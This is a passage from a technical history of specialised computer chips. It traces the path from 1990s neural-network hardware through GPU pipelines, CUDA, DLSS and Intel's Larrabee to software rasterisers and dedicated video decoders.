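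That success suggests that the main problem was a lack of demand. LeCun recalls that large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech, and ordinary chips soon ran networks of that size fast enough. Sharp and Mitsubishi built CNAPS prototypes that read several hundred printed Japanese characters a second, against 10 to 50 for products on the market, but neither prototype had gone on sale by 1995. Neural chips were more useful in particle physics, and *Survey of neural network hardware* (Lindsey and Lindblad, 1995) takes its examples of applications from that field. The H1 experiment, which studied collisions between electrons and protons, used CNAPS boards to help decide which collisions to record. These decisions must be made far faster than a cheque needs to be read, but few laboratories needed chips for this purpose.

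Some chips were also built for the wrong networks. Intel and Nestor's Ni1000 could classify 33,000 patterns a second by comparing each with up to 1,024 stored examples. But Hammerstrom estimated that more than 90 per cent of neural-network applications used backpropagation or a variant of it, which was not one of the two training methods supplied with the Ni1000. LeCun blames the failure of the early chips partly on the choice of networks and partly on inflexibility. But inflexibility cannot be the whole explanation, since CNAPS and T0 were both programmable and neither found a large market.

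Neural networks became popular again around 2012, with much larger datasets, cheap GPUs and free software. Google's TPU later used the same kind of grid as SYNAPSE-1, so the designers of the 1990s had the right idea about the arithmetic. Asanović, whose doctorate was on neural-network hardware, has joked that he was "twenty years too early". But the chips of the 1990s would have been little use by then. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest had about 60 million weights, and a CNAPS chip had room for 262,144 at 8 bits each.

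## 3D graphics chips: fixed stages, then programmable ones, 1982 to 2026

The GPUs that revived neural networks in the 2010s descend from 3D graphics chips that users could not program. Unlike the neural chips of the 1990s, these graphics chips had millions of buyers. Their makers later replaced several of the fixed stages with programmable processors, and 3D drawing never moved back to CPUs.

### How a scene becomes pixels

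A graphics program describes a scene as thousands or millions of triangles. Each corner, or *vertex*, has a position and usually a colour and the direction in which the surface faces. The triangles pass through a series of stages, the *graphics pipeline*:

1. *Transform.* Multiply each vertex's position by a 4-by-4 grid of numbers that represents the viewpoint, then divide by distance so that far objects look smaller. The result is the vertex's place on the screen.
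2. *Light.* Calculate how much light each vertex reflects. For a matt surface this is the dot product of the direction it faces and the direction of the lamp, or zero if that is negative.
3. *Rasterise.* Find the pixels that the triangle covers. Each edge has a formula ax + by + c that is positive on one side of the edge and negative on the other, and a pixel lies inside the triangle if all three formulas are positive there.
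4. *Texture.* Look up each pixel's colour in a stored image, such as a picture of bricks. The point usually falls between four stored colours, so the chip averages them and gives the nearer ones more weight.
5. *Depth test and blend.* Discard the pixel if something nearer already covers it. For a transparent surface, mix the two colours: new = α × incoming + (1 − α) × old.

A 1,024 by 768 screen redrawn 60 times a second needs 47 million pixels a second, and several times as many where objects overlap. A chip can work on many vertices or pixels at once because they hardly depend on one another. Graphics has three of the four properties that Thompson and Spanuth think favour specialised hardware. It lacks the fourth, a low need for memory access, because the chip must constantly access memory for textures and depth values.

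### From microcode to fixed circuits

In *The Geometry Engine* (1982), James Clark of Stanford University described a chip for the geometry calculations in 3D graphics. Up to twelve identical copies worked in a pipeline. Four multiplied each point by the viewpoint matrix, six cut away whatever lay outside the view, with one chip for each boundary, and two scaled the result to the screen. A setting loaded at power-on determined each chip's job.

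The pipeline finished a point every 15 microseconds, or 67,000 a second. Clark put its effective speed at 5 million floating-point operations a second, or 75 per point. In 15 microseconds, the system's main processor, an 8-megahertz Motorola 68000, ran only 120 clock cycles, about enough for two whole-number multiplications.

To its users, the Geometry Engine was a fixed-function chip. Internally, it ran microcode from a store that filled the upper third of the chip, but it could not fetch its own instructions. The main processor had to send it every command, such as loading a matrix or drawing a line, along with the data.

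Clark founded Silicon Graphics (SGI) to sell workstations with these chips. By 1988 an SGI system drew 100,000 lit, four-sided polygons a second (Akeley and Jermoluk, 1988, *High-performance polygon rendering*).

Graphics cards for personal computers started with the later stages of the pipeline. 3dfx's Voodoo Graphics card of 1996 textured, depth-tested and blended up to 50 million pixels a second, but left transform and lighting to the PC's CPU. Nvidia's GeForce 256 of 1999 moved those two stages onto the graphics chip, also as fixed functions. *GeForce4* (Montrym and Moreton, 2002) gives peak speeds of 25 million polygons and 1 billion pixels a second for the first two GeForce generations.

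If one of SGI's four-sided polygons counts as two triangles, the GeForce 2 of 2000 was 125 times as fast as SGI's 1988 workstation. That is a gain of about 50 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which CPUs were improving, although it compares the GeForce 2's peak speed with the speed SGI said its workstation achieved. Over the same period, the hardware shrank from a workstation to an add-in card for a home computer.

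### Effects the settings did not offer

A fixed pixel pipeline could combine one or two textures with the lighting and blend the result into the picture. Programmers who wanted more drew the same triangles several times. To show a polished brick wall under a lamp, for example, they could:

1. draw the wall with a texture that held only the lamp's pattern of light;
2. draw it again with the brick texture, and set the blending stage to multiply each new colour by the one already on the screen;
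3. draw it a third time with a picture of the room, and set the blending stage to add.

The result is light × brick + reflection, which no single setting on the chip could produce. Programmers were using the blending stage for arithmetic and the screen memory to store intermediate results.

Each pass repeated the transform and rasterising work and rewrote the screen memory. At 1 billion pixels a second, a chip could draw every pixel of a 1,024-by-768 screen 21 times per frame. If three surfaces overlapped at a typical pixel, each surface could have seven passes. Using several passes also reduced accuracy, because screen memory usually had only 256 levels for each colour. If one pass darkened a wall to a quarter of its brightness, only 64 levels were left, and brightening it again in a later pass produced visible bands.

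Nvidia's *register combiners*, which arrived with the GeForce 256, did more of this arithmetic in one pass. A combiner took four inputs, such as texture colours, the lighting colour or constants, and calculated A × B + C × D or a pair of dot products. The GeForce 256 had two in a row, followed by a final mixing step. Programmers used the dot products for bump mapping, in which a texture stored the direction the surface faced at each point. The chip could then calculate the lighting for each pixel, so a flat wall appeared to have grooves between its bricks. A row of combiners resembled a very short program, but it had no branches and could not be made longer.

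In a paper promoting the GeForce 3, Nvidia complained that developers all chose from "the same hard-coded palette of effects" and produced games that looked alike. Nvidia was selling the chip as the solution, but programmers' use of rendering passes and combiners shows that they really were working around the fixed settings.

Montrym and Moreton write that in 2001 chip designers could either build memory into the chip to draw simple pixels faster, or use programs to calculate better ones. Sony had already taken the first approach with the PlayStation 2. Nvidia took the second, which required the chip to avoid wasting long calculations on pixels that other objects would cover.

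### Programs for vertices and pixels

The GeForce 3 (2001) was Nvidia's first chip to let users write programs for vertices. A vertex program could bend a character's skin around a moving joint, or turn a flat surface into waves by adding a sine function to its height. *A User-Programmable Vertex Engine* (2001), Nvidia's paper on the design, says it evolved from a highly tuned fixed-function pipeline that took considerable knowledge to program. Nvidia's engineers had presumably been programming the transform and lighting stages already, much as Clark wrote the Geometry Engine's microcode. If so, opening the stage to users was a smaller step than building a programmable processor from nothing.

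Nvidia restricted the programs to keep them fast. Each one worked on a single vertex and could not use the results from any other, so the hardware could process many vertices at once. The stages around the vertex engine stayed fixed.

The pixel stage became programmable later than the vertex stage. Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008) explain in *NVIDIA Tesla* that vertex hardware already did complex, high-precision arithmetic, whereas designers had optimised pixel hardware for filtering textures at lower precision. The GeForce 3's pixel stage had many more settings than before, but ATI's Radeon 9700 of 2002 was the first chip in their account with a programmable floating-point pixel processor.

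Programmers call both kinds of program *shaders*. Microsoft's DirectX, the interface that most PC games use, set the minimum size of program that a chip had to accept. Lindholm and Oberman (2007), in *The NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GPU*, list how these limits grew:

| | DirectX 8 | DirectX 9, shader model 2 | DirectX 9, shader model 3 | DirectX 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a vertex program | 128 | 256 | 512 | 65,536 |
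| Instructions in a pixel program | 12 | 96 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Constants for a pixel program | 8 | 32 | 224 | 65,536 |
| Branches that depend on the pixel's data | no | no | yes | yes |

Vertex programs also gained abilities that had belonged to the pixel stage. According to Nvidia's *GPU Gems 2*, the GeForce 6 was the first GPU whose vertex programs could read textures. Nvidia was now designing two kinds of processor that did nearly the same things.

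### One kind of processor for every stage

Separate vertex and pixel processors also sat idle much of the time. A scene with large triangles has few vertices and many pixels, so the vertex processors were often idle, while a scene with many small triangles left the pixel processors idle. Designers usually built about three pixel processors for each vertex processor, but no fixed ratio suited every scene.

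Nvidia's GeForce 7900 GTX had 8 vertex processors and 24 pixel processors. Suppose a scene needs V units of vertex work and P units of pixel work. If all processors are equally fast, the times are

separate processors: max(V/8, P/24)

shared processors: (V + P)/32

The two designs are equally fast when vertices are a quarter of the work. If vertices are 5 per cent of the work, the separate design takes 27 per cent longer than the other, and if they are 60 per cent, it takes 2.4 times as long. Lindholm and Oberman show both a pixel-heavy and a balanced mix in a single game, *Company of Heroes*.

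The GeForce 8800, which Nvidia released in November 2006, ran vertex and pixel programs on the same 128 processors. Microsoft's Xbox 360 had used a shared design a year earlier. DirectX 10 had just added a third programmable stage, for whole triangles, which would have made a fixed ratio even harder to choose. Real chips share work less perfectly than the formula assumes, and Lindholm and colleagues count load balancing among their more challenging design problems.

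The 8800's peak speed was 576 billion floating-point operations a second, against 232 billion for the 7900 GTX. It also had about two and a half times as many transistors, so peak speed per transistor had hardly changed. The gain from sharing processors came from keeping more of them busy.

The 8800 limited the overhead of programmability by running *threads* (in graphics, one for each vertex or pixel) in groups of 32, which Nvidia calls warps. The chip fetches and decodes each instruction once for all 32 threads, which reduces the per-instruction overhead that Hameed and colleagues found in ordinary processors. If the threads of a warp take different branches, the chip runs each branch in turn while the other threads wait. Each group of eight processors holds 24 warps and can switch to another when one is waiting for memory. The whole chip can keep 12,288 threads in progress.

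### CUDA

Scientists had already been using GPUs for calculations, but they had to express them as graphics operations. They stored their numbers as the colours of a texture and drew a rectangle, so that the pixel program ran once for each result.

CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for the GeForce 8800 and its successors, let programmers write in C. To add two lists of a million numbers, a CPU program loops through them, adding one pair at a time. In CUDA, the programmer replaces the loop with a function that adds one pair, then starts a million threads to run it. Each thread uses its own ID number to find its pair.

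Threads in the same block of up to 512 share a small, fast memory and can wait for one another. Different blocks run independently, so the same compiled program works on a chip with eight processors or one with hundreds. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia reported that customers' unchanged C programs ran up to twice as fast on its next design, which had 240 processors.

The graphics market paid for most of the work that made the GPU a general-purpose chip. Nvidia did have to give the GeForce 8800 instructions that could read and write any memory address, which CUDA programs depended on and graphics had not needed. But Lindholm and colleagues write that the generality needed to share processors between vertices and pixels had already "opened the door" to general computing. Much of what made the GPU useful beyond graphics was therefore a by-product of drawing games more efficiently.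 *Graphics and Computing GPUs*, an introduction for students by Nickolls and Kirk, describes a GPU as part of every PC, laptop and workstation.

### Which stages stayed fixed

The 8800 still used dedicated circuits to rasterise triangles, filter textures, test depth and blend colours. Its programmable processors could not have filtered textures as fast, for example. The circuits in a GeForce 8800 Ultra could filter 38.4 billion colours a second. Doing this in a program would take three interpolations for each of a colour's four components, at about two instructions per interpolation. That is about 24 instructions per colour, or 920 billion a second, but the Ultra's 128 processors together could issue only 192 billion.

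The 8800 also had fixed circuits for the depth test, which could reject up to 256 hidden pixels per clock cycle, or about 150 billion a second, before any pixel programs ran. Doing this in software would have used most of the programmable processors' capacity, even at one instruction per pixel. The circuits for the final depth test and blending sit beside the memory, and each handles its own sixth of it, so two circuits never try to update the same pixel.

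There is also little demand for new ways to rasterise. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, calls rasterising a "bounded" stage, because once the resolution is set and the visible surfaces are known, extra computing adds almost nothing to the picture. More computing improves lighting and materials, the stages that became programmable.

Lu also derives a rule for when a fixed circuit is worth its space on a chip, assuming that the stages run one after another. If the circuit is R times as efficient as the programmable processors, its stage must account for more than 1/R of the work, so a circuit 10 times as efficient needs a stage that makes up more than a tenth. In a graphics pipeline, however, the stages overlap, and if the mix of work never changed, any circuit more efficient than the processors would be worth its space. With R = 10 and a stage that makes up 5 per cent of the work,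 the circuit would need half a per cent of the chip, and the whole job would take 4.5 per cent less time.

The best design for an overlapping pipeline therefore depends on whether the mix of work can be predicted. Vertex and pixel processors could do each other's work almost as efficiently, and the balance between vertex and pixel work was unpredictable, so merging the processors made sense. Texture filtering circuits are so much more efficient than programs doing the same job that they are worth having even if they are sometimes idle.

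### Ray tracing and neural rendering

In 2018 Nvidia added a new fixed stage for *ray tracing*, which follows a ray of light backwards from a pixel to find the triangle it came from, whereas rasterising starts with a triangle and finds its pixels. More rays then go from that point to the lights and to whatever the surface reflects, which gives accurate shadows and reflections. Testing every ray against every triangle would be far too slow, so the software sorts the triangles into a tree of boxes within boxes. If a ray misses a box, it misses everything inside. A million triangles fit into a tree about 20 levels deep, so a ray may need only dozens of tests.

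The ray-tracing units introduced with the GeForce RTX 20 series move rays through this tree and test them against the boxes and triangles. Ordinary shaders then calculate the colour where a ray lands. Shaders are poorly suited to the search because neighbouring rays can take different paths through the tree, and a warp has to run every path its rays take.

Games have time to trace only a few rays per pixel, which leaves the picture grainy. Neural networks then clean it up, using matrix units that Nvidia put into the same chips. Lu argues that this shifts the useful work again, from tracing more rays to improving the network, because extra rays add little once a network can recover a good image from a few.

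The networks also enlarge the picture and generate whole frames, a set of techniques Nvidia calls DLSS. According to Nvidia's September 2026 announcement of DLSS 5, they can now draw 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen. The GPU renders a quarter of the pixels in one frame out of six, or 1/24 of the total.

This change made one fixed circuit unnecessary. Generating a frame between two rendered ones requires the *optical flow*, a map of how each part of the image has moved. On the GeForce RTX 40 series of 2022, a dedicated circuit calculated it, and a neural network then drew one extra frame. Drawing several extra frames this way would have required running both for each one. Nvidia (2025), announcing DLSS 4, reports that it replaced the optical-flow hardware with a neural network, which made the calculation faster. It also redesigned the network that draws the frames so that most of it runs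 once per rendered frame, and reduced its running time and memory use.

This change of algorithm favoured a more programmable unit on the same chip. Nvidia does not give separate timings for the circuit and its replacement, so the size of the gain is unclear. By contrast, in the same product Nvidia moved the spacing of the extra frames from CPU software, whose timing was too uneven, to the new chips' display hardware.

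Programmable chips can also improve after they are sold. DLSS 4 switched its main image networks from convolutional networks to a transformer, a newer design, on every RTX chip back to 2018. Nvidia (2026) then released a second version of the transformer for the same chips. DLSS 5 adds realistic lighting and materials as a last stage of the pipeline. When Nvidia first showed it in March 2026, it needed two of the company's fastest cards. By September Nvidia had made it five times as fast, and it ran on one. Six weeks later, Nvidia's *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026) announced a model twice as fast again.

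The new stage still takes a lot of computation. Nvidia advertised 233 frames a second for one basketball game on an RTX 5080, but TechSpot's *This Is How DLSS 5 Actually Performs (According to Nvidia)* points out that five of every six frames were generated rather than rendered, so the card was rendering only about 39 a second.

### Why CPUs did not catch up

The formula for how long a lead lasts assumes a design that never changes, but graphics companies kept replacing theirs. Lindholm and colleagues wrote in 2008 that GPU performance on parallel work had been doubling every 12 to 18 months, or growing 59 to 100 per cent a year. CPUs were gaining only 23 per cent a year by then, so the GPU's lead would have grown by 29 to 63 per cent a year. Sales to gamers paid for the new designs, and makers of Lisp machines and neural chips never had a market that large.

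Individual companies still failed. Nvidia bought most of 3dfx's assets at the end of 2000, and the IEEE Computer Society records that SGI was sold out of bankruptcy in 2009. Both had lost customers to other companies' graphics chips, not to CPUs running graphics software.

Whether the GPU is still a dedicated chip depends on the definition. Thompson and Spanuth count it as one because it cannot run most software. Lu argues that "programmable" has never had a fixed meaning, and that a design built around one kind of work comes to count as general-purpose once that work is common enough. By Thompson and Spanuth's definition, the GPU is a dedicated accelerator that kept its lead over CPUs, while by Lu's it became the general-purpose chip that later accelerators had to beat. Lu's definition fits the history better, since scientists and neural-network researchers bought GPUs for work unrelated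 to graphics.

In 3D graphics, software overtook hardware inside the graphics chip. Shaders replaced the fixed lighting stage, and a neural network replaced the optical-flow circuit. As their display processor grew, Myer and Sutherland had put the extra power into the main machine. Graphics companies instead kept that power on the graphics chip and let every program use it. The rasteriser remained a fixed circuit, although Intel spent years trying to replace it with software on Larrabee, a chip full of small CPUs.

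## Larrabee and the attempt to do graphics in software, 2005 to 2021

Intel began the Larrabee project in 2005, when GPUs were taking a growing share of what PC makers spent on chips. According to the IEEE Computer Society, Intel wanted its own GPU-like product to counter them. While Nvidia and ATI were making their graphics chips programmable one stage at a time, Intel started from ordinary processor cores and planned to implement almost the whole graphics pipeline in software.

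The cores would use x86, the instruction set of PC processors and the basis of Intel's business. Matt Pharr, who worked on Larrabee, recalls in *ispc origins* (2018) that this won over Intel's executives. He imagines them reasoning that x86 could do anything, so Intel didn't need a "weird GPU architecture". Pharr also thought the idea was reasonable for quite a long time.

### Many small cores

A normal CPU core spends much of its area on running one program quickly, for example by searching ahead for instructions it can run early. *Larrabee* (Seiler, Carmean and colleagues, 2008) compares two chips of about the same area and power. One has two such cores, each operating on 4 numbers at once, so the chip does 8 operations per clock cycle. The other has ten simple cores, similar to Larrabee's and based on Intel's Pentium of the early 1990s. Each has a vector unit, a circuit that applies one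 instruction to 16 numbers at once. That chip does 160 operations per cycle, 20 times as many, but has only half the peak speed on a single ordinary program.

Wider vector units are harder to use fully. Early analysis suggested that typical pixel programs would use 88 per cent of a 16-wide unit. Branches are the main difficulty, as with Nvidia's warps. Larrabee tests a branch's condition on 16 pixels at once, stores the results as a 16-bit *mask* and runs both branches, each changing only the pixels its mask selects.

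Larrabee also handled memory more like a PC than a GPU. On a GeForce 8, programmers had to copy shared data into 16-kilobyte memories, each shared by eight processors. Each Larrabee core had 256 kilobytes of second-level cache, and the hardware kept all the caches *coherent*, meaning that when one core changed a number, the hardware removed outdated copies from the other caches. Cores could therefore share data without explicit copying.

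### Drawing one tile at a time

Larrabee's graphics software divided the screen into square tiles and drew a frame as follows:

1. Each core takes a batch of triangles, calculates their positions on the screen and finds which tiles each triangle touches.
2. It adds the triangle to a list for each of those tiles.
3. When the lists are complete, each core takes one tile, loads its pixels into the cache and draws the triangles on its list in their original order.
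4. It writes the finished tile to memory and takes another.

A tile of 128 by 128 pixels, with 4 bytes of colour and 4 of depth for each pixel, takes up 128 kilobytes, half of a core's second-level cache. Each pixel therefore travels to memory and back only once, however many triangles cover it. Seiler and colleagues calculated that, for frames from three PC games, drawing the triangles in the usual way, without sorting them into tiles, would have needed 1.5 to 7 times as much memory traffic.

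The software rasteriser used the vector unit to test 16 areas at a time. It divided a 64-by-64-pixel tile into 16 blocks and tested them against the triangle's three edges. Blocks wholly inside or outside the triangle needed no more testing. The rasteriser divided each remaining block into 16 smaller ones, and then into single pixels.

Seiler and colleagues accepted that a dedicated circuit rasterises more efficiently at full speed. But rasterising took only 3.2 per cent of the time in two of their games, *Half-Life 2: Episode Two* and *Gears of War*. It took 20.1 per cent in *F.E.A.R.*, which draws many extra shapes to work out its shadows. A fixed circuit is the wrong size for at least one of these loads. It also needs its triangles in order, so dozens of cores would have to wait for one another. Larrabee's cores worked through the stages one after another, so Lu's rule for fixed circuits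 applies. A rasterising circuit would have had to be 31 times as efficient as the cores to justify its space in the first two games, but only 5 times as efficient in *F.E.A.R.*

Even people on the project were surprised that software was fast enough. In *Rasterization on Larrabee*, Abrash (2009) admitted he had thought the chip would obviously need a hardware rasteriser.

Intel kept one major stage of the pipeline in hardware, texture filtering. Seiler and colleagues estimated that filtering in software would take 12 to 40 times as long, depending on whether the textures were compressed. They gave four reasons:

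- Texture colours usually have 8 bits per component, which wastes most of a 32-bit vector lane.
- Each result needs a two-by-two block of texture colours from an arbitrary position, and picking these out efficiently takes special circuits.
- Loading all those colours into the vector unit would overload its registers.
- Dedicated circuits decompress textures far more efficiently than a CPU program does.

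### What the simulations predicted

The 2008 results came from simulations. Seiler and colleagues captured frames from the three games and wrote optimised code for the most expensive parts of the drawing. They ran that code in detailed simulators until the simulations covered 90 per cent of the clock cycles. At 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, about 10 cores running at 1 gigahertz could draw each sampled frame of *Half-Life 2: Episode Two* in a sixtieth of a second. The other two games needed about 25 cores. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cores, and at 48 cores it was 7 to 10 per cent below a proportional increase.

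The game tests did not include a GPU for comparison. Twenty-five cores at 1 gigahertz have a peak speed of 800 billion floating-point operations a second, 1.4 times that of the GeForce 8800, which had been on sale since 2006. The Larrabee chip that Intel later gave to developers had 32 cores at 1.2 gigahertz, according to *Larrabee information*, a page by Forsyth, one of its architects. That is equivalent to 38 of the simulated cores. At that speed, it could have drawn all three games at about 90 frames a second or more. But Seiler and colleagues measured only computing speed, without accounting for limits on memory bandwidth, and the games were already several years old by the time the chip was ready.

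### Demonstrations and cancellation

In September 2009 Intel demonstrated Larrabee with a ray-traced version of *Enemy Territory: Quake Wars*. PC Perspective's *Intel admits Larabee was 'impractical' and power hungry* (2010) calls that year's demonstrations very underwhelming. At a supercomputing conference in November, Intel showed a Larrabee chip, with its clock speed raised slightly, multiplying large matrices at just over 1 trillion floating-point operations a second. The peak for 32 cores at 1.2 gigahertz is 1.23 trillion, so the chip was probably already close to its limit. That same month AMD released a two-chip graphics card with a peak of 4.6 trillion, though real programs would have reached only part of that.

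On 4 December 2009 Intel cancelled the graphics card and said it would offer Larrabee to software developers instead. On 25 May 2010 it confirmed that it would not sell a separate graphics product, "at least in the short-term". Smith (2010), in *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU*, reports that Intel would focus on the graphics built into its CPUs and adapt Larrabee for scientific computing.

### Why Larrabee never became a graphics card

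Intel officially blamed delays, and its spokesperson said in December 2009 that both the silicon and the software were "behind where we hoped to be". SemiAccurate, a news site that relied on unofficial information, reported that the first chips ran at less than a quarter of their target speed and used far too much power. Intel fixed most of the faults only in late 2009, when the chip was more than a year and a half late.

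Delay was damaging because GPU performance was doubling every 12 to 18 months. If a chip that would have matched the best GPU on its planned release date came out 18 months late, the best GPU would by then be 2 to 2.8 times as fast.

A second version on schedule could have fixed the delay, but Tom Piazza, a senior Intel graphics engineer, described other problems in September 2010. He thought it "impractical to try to do all the functions in software" because the software was too complex and the chip did too little work per watt. He also said he didn't think Intel would ever release a graphics product based on Larrabee.

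Piazza also said that a rasteriser "wants to be fixed function", because the circuit takes up so little area for what it does. Seiler and colleagues had argued for rasterising in software because it takes a small share of the time. Both arguments can be right, because a circuit that works alongside the cores does not have to meet Lu's rule, but Larrabee's designers believed that a single circuit would delay their cores.

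A software pipeline also needs constant work. In a talk at Stanford in January 2010, Forsyth said that Larrabee could run 20 different rendering pipelines on the same hardware, and that unfortunately it had to. He talked about releasing a new renderer for a popular game six months after the game came out. Nvidia and AMD also tuned their drivers for particular games, but their pipelines were mostly in hardware and worked the same way for every game.

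Smith blames the x86 cores, as Nvidia and AMD had done before the cancellation, and writes that Larrabee could not compete in games written for the standard graphics interfaces. The vector unit took up only about a third of each core, so the rest of the core was certainly a large overhead. But any programmable chip would have needed much of that area for caches and control, and nobody has published a measurement of how much overhead x86 itself added.

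In 2016 Forsyth argued in a blog post that Larrabee had not failed. According to PC Perspective, its software supported all the features of DirectX 11 and ran hundreds of games. Forsyth also pointed out that Intel's later products for scientific computing used the same chip on nearly the same board. The main physical difference was a missing video connector.

Forsyth's evidence shows that software could do the work of the fixed stages correctly, but not how fast the chip could do it within a graphics card's limits, which was the point of Piazza's complaint about power. Intel never sold the card, so no reviewer timed it against a GeForce or a Radeon. Collectors have since started up test cards, but they cannot run games on them because there are no 3D drivers.

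### Xeon Phi and AVX-512

Intel gave developers the original Larrabee chip under the name Knights Ferry. In 2012 it began selling the next version, Knights Corner, under the brand Xeon Phi. Intel's main selling point was that scientists could recompile their existing programs instead of rewriting them in CUDA. But a recompiled program that didn't use the vector unit had only one-sixteenth of the chip's arithmetic capacity and ran on slow, Pentium-like cores. Pharr went on to write ispc, a compiler that, like CUDA, takes code written for one data item and runs it on many at once, using a CPU's vector lanes.

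Xeon Phi did well for a time. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine with 48,000 of the cards, led the list of the world's fastest supercomputers from 2013 until 2016. A second generation, which could run as a computer's main processor, followed in 2016. Intel cancelled the third generation in 2017 and took its last orders for Xeon Phi in 2019. By then Nvidia's GPUs dominated both scientific computing and neural networks, and Intel's ordinary server chips had similar vector units.

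Those units use AVX-512, a set of instructions descended from Larrabee's. The instructions work on 512 bits at a time, or 16 numbers of 32 bits, and keep Larrabee's masks. They can also load 16 numbers from 16 unrelated places in memory, which made Larrabee almost three times as fast on simple calculations with sparse matrices (those made up mostly of zeros). Intel added AVX-512 to its server CPUs in 2017 and dropped it from its desktop chips in late 2021, and AMD adopted it in 2022. Larrabee's most widely used descendant is therefore an improvement to the CPU, like MMX, which brought small-number arithmetic to the Pentium in the 1990s.

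### Software against hardware on the same GPU

We cannot tell from Larrabee's history how much it was held back by software rasterising and how much by Intel's delays. Laine and Karras (2011), in *High-Performance Software Rasterization on GPUs*, avoided this problem by running software and hardware rasterising on the same chip. They worked at Nvidia and wrote a complete pixel pipeline in CUDA for its GeForce GTX 480. Like Larrabee's, it sorted triangles into tiles. They timed it against the card's fixed-function circuits on five scenes, two of them from games.

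The software was 1.5 to 8 times slower than the hardware. For a scene from the game *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.* at 1,024 by 768 pixels, the software took 2.31 milliseconds and the hardware took 0.39 milliseconds. At 60 frames a second, a game has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame, so the software would use about 2 milliseconds more of that time. Laine and Karras left out complex shading because the same processors do it in both cases. A real game would therefore slow down much less than the ratios suggest.

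They also estimated that a circuit to find which pixels a triangle covers, which is what Piazza meant by a rasteriser, would have made the software only 3 to 7 per cent faster, while access to the GPU's existing blending circuits would have made it up to 80 per cent faster. Most of the software's time went on fetching and sorting data, and on updating the picture in the right order.

### Triangles the size of a pixel

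Nanite, the geometry system in Epic Games' Unreal Engine 5, was software's clearest win. It divides objects into clusters of 128 triangles and chooses a level of detail at which any error is smaller than a pixel (Karis, 2021). Many of the triangles are therefore about the size of a pixel, and fixed rasterisers handle such small triangles badly. A GPU of the time could start at most four triangles per clock cycle, and its rasteriser passed on pixels in two-by-two blocks, so a triangle covering one pixel could waste three-quarters of a block.

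Nanite's software rasteriser skips sorting triangles into tiles. One thread per vertex calculates that vertex's screen position. Then one thread per triangle loops over the pixels in the smallest rectangle around the triangle, tests each pixel against the three edges and writes those inside.

Thousands of threads may write to the same pixel at once, so Nanite does the depth test on a single 64-bit number. The top 30 bits hold the depth, with larger values for nearer surfaces, and the other 34 identify the triangle. A GPU instruction compares the new number with the stored one and keeps the larger, in one step that no other thread can interrupt. The pixel therefore ends up with the nearest triangle, whatever order the threads run in. Nanite calculates colours and materials afterwards, only for the visible triangles.

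Karis found Nanite's software rasteriser three times as fast on average as its best version for the hardware rasteriser, and faster still when all the triangles were tiny. Nanite uses software for clusters whose triangle edges are shorter than 32 pixels, a much higher limit than Karis had expected, and sends larger triangles to the hardware.

*CuRast* (Schütz, Lipp and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to an Nvidia RTX 5090, with a software rasteriser that also uses 64-bit numbers for the depth test. The table compares its results for a distant view of each scene with those of Laine and Karras at 1,024 by 768 pixels.

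| Test | Scene | Triangles | Hardware (ms) | Software (ms) | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laine and Karras, GTX 480 | *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.* | 349,000 | 0.39 | 2.31 | hardware, 5.9× |
| | *Call of Juarez* | 546,000 | 0.67 | 3.28 | hardware, 4.9× |
| | Buddha statue | 1.09 million | 1.07 | 2.66 | hardware, 2.5× |
| | San Miguel, with dense plants | 5.44 million | 5.43 | 9.48 | hardware, 1.7× |
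| Schütz and colleagues, RTX 5090 | Sponza, a building | 262,000 | 0.018 | 0.239 | hardware, 13× |
| | Lantern | 1 million | 0.042 | 0.128 | hardware, 3× |
| | Stone lion | 60 million | 2.56 | 0.93 | software, 2.7× |
| | Venice | 400 million | 17.1 | 5.38 | software, 3.2× |

Small triangles alone do not make software rendering faster than hardware. The triangles in the Buddha scene covered only 1.4 pixels on average, and Laine and Karras's software renderer was still 2.5 times slower than the hardware. It followed all the usual rules, including drawing triangles in order so that transparent surfaces blend correctly. Nanite's trick keeps only the nearest surface, and CuRast does not support blending. Nanite's trick also depends on a 64-bit hardware instruction, and CUDA had no suitable one when the first software pipelines for GPUs appeared.

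Software can therefore take over rasterising and the depth test when triangles are tiny and opaque, and blending when a program needs an effect that the fixed circuits lack. The fixed rasteriser is still better for large triangles. Texture filtering is the hardest stage to move to software, because Intel estimated that it would run 12 to 40 times slower there. But GPU programs can call the texture circuits, so a software rasteriser doesn't have to replace them.

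Software has beaten hardware at drawing tiny triangles, but only hardware designed for larger ones. Schütz and colleagues cite a design by Brunhaver and others for a rasteriser specialised for tiny triangles, which would match the GTX 480's triangle rate with less than 1 per cent of its area and power. Karis agrees that such hardware could use less power than Nanite's software, but doubts that it would be a better use of transistors than more general-purpose processors.

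## Video decoders, Bitcoin miners and molecular-dynamics machines: dedicated chips that kept their lead

Software took over part of the fixed rasteriser's work when game makers began to draw triangles too small for it. Fixed circuits do better when the task stays the same. In video playback, Bitcoin mining and molecular simulation, dedicated chips have stayed ahead of general-purpose ones for more than ten years, through several generations of both.

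### Playing video

A modern video standard specifies exactly which pictures a decoder must produce from a compressed stream, but not how to compress the video. Engineers can therefore keep improving the encoders that compress the video, and every decoder already sold for that standard will play the result.

A video decoder unpacks the stream one symbol at a time, copies blocks of pixels from other frames, adds corrections and smooths the edges between blocks. Vector instructions help little with the unpacking because each symbol depends on the ones before it, but a small circuit does it efficiently.

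Kränzler, Herglotz and Kaup (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Software and Hardware Energy Efficiency of Video Decoders*, measured the energy that software and hardware needed to decode the same videos. The table also shows how much data each standard needs, relative to VP9, for the same measured picture quality.

| Standard | Published | Data needed, against VP9 | Hardware energy as a share of software energy |
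|---|---|---|---|
| AVC (H.264) | 2003 | +27% | 5.2% |
| VP9 | 2013 | – | 4.6% |
| HEVC | 2013 | −17% | 4.4% |
| AV1 | 2018 | −44% | 8.9% |
| VVC | 2020 | −52% | no hardware tested |

The hardware used between a twenty-third and an eleventh of the energy the programs did, even though the programs relied heavily on vector instructions. Compared with programs without those instructions, it used about a fiftieth. For AV1, vector code cut the hardware's energy advantage by a factor of four, to elevenfold.

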